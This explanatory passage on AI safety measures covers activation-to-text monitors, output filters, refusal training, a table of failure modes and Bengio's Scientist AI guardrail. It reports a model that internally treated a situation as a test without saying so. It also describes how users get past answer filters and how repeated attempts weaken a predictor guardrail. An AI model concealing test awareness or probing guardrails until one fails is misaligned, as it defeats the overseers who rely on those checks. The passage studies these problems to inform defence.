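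*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the description has to carry information about *h*. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally treated the situation as a test but never mentioned one in its text.

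A monitor of written reasoning would miss that kind of fact. But the training rewards only reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods, which a monitor deciding on a payment in milliseconds wouldn't have time to do.

Lindsey said in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to fully explain how models work, which proved difficult, to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic has built production monitors on it, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company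 can reasonably add one to its gate, but shouldn't loosen a spending limit because of it.

### Restricting what the system says

The filters on weapons answers and the short list given to a low-bandwidth oracle leave the system free to think and limit only what its readers receive. They closely resemble the execution gate, because showing someone a text is an effect. Like the gate, they depend on control of the software around the model. Maiwald and colleagues note that anyone running an open-weight model can remove a classifier that screens its answers. Rathi and Radford observe that even when the developer keeps control, people find easy ways to word requests that get past such filters.

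Training a model to refuse is another way to limit what it says. In an experiment by Rathi and Radford, models trained on data with the medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. A developer can therefore use both safeguards together, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject wouldn't know when to refuse.

The four kinds of limit stop different failures.

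| Failure | Limit on learning | Limit on thinking | Limit on answers | Gate on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email's wording reveals the company's maximum price | Works, if the agent never gets the figure | Little help | Helps, if answers are short and few | Little help, if the email is allowed |
| Five clerks' savings leave no spare film | No help | No help, because the agent must think about stock | No help | Only with a rule about spare stock |
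| A novice asks how to make a virus | Helps until someone supplies the text | Helps, at a cost to medicine | Helps while the developer controls the model | Helps at the DNA manufacturer |
| A model finds an attack on encryption | Little help | Works, if nobody runs the search | Helps until someone steals the result | Little help |
| An agent sends police a false tip | No help | Little help | No help, if it covers only replies to users | Works |

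### A system that only predicts

The last approach changes the kind of system developers build. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part proposes theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing what each theory predicts:

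*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data).

Suppose Norpack's deliveries have been late. The system gives a 70% probability to a shortage of drivers, which would make the next delivery 40% likely to be late, and a 30% probability to approaching bankruptcy, which would make it 90% likely. Using both theories, the system calculates the chance of a late delivery as 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 55%. A system that settled on the more likely theory would answer 40%.

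Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause serious harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. This would add the estimate of harm that was missing when the purchasing agent paid every small supplier on the last permitted day. A good enough predictor could have shown that one of the suppliers was likely to fail.

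In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the design. In later accounts of the design, he put more emphasis on separating what people say from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so a letter from Norpack promising punctual delivery makes the model more likely to write further promises. A Scientist AI should treat the letter as evidence that Norpack wrote those words, and estimate separately whether they are true.

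The usual objection is that anyone can use a good predictor to choose plans. A short program can generate a thousand plans, use the predictor to estimate the probability that each would achieve some goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The predictor still has no goal, but together with the program it behaves like an agent. As with Yudkowsky's one-line shell command, the safety of the design then depends on who has a copy of the predictor.

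Even when the company honestly uses the predictor as a guardrail, the guardrail gets weaker if the agent can keep trying, because each attempt is another chance for the predictor to miss a harmful plan. Repeated attempts had the same effect on the judges in Ray's paper. The company can limit the number of attempts, but that also limits the search for good plans it wanted the agent to carry out.
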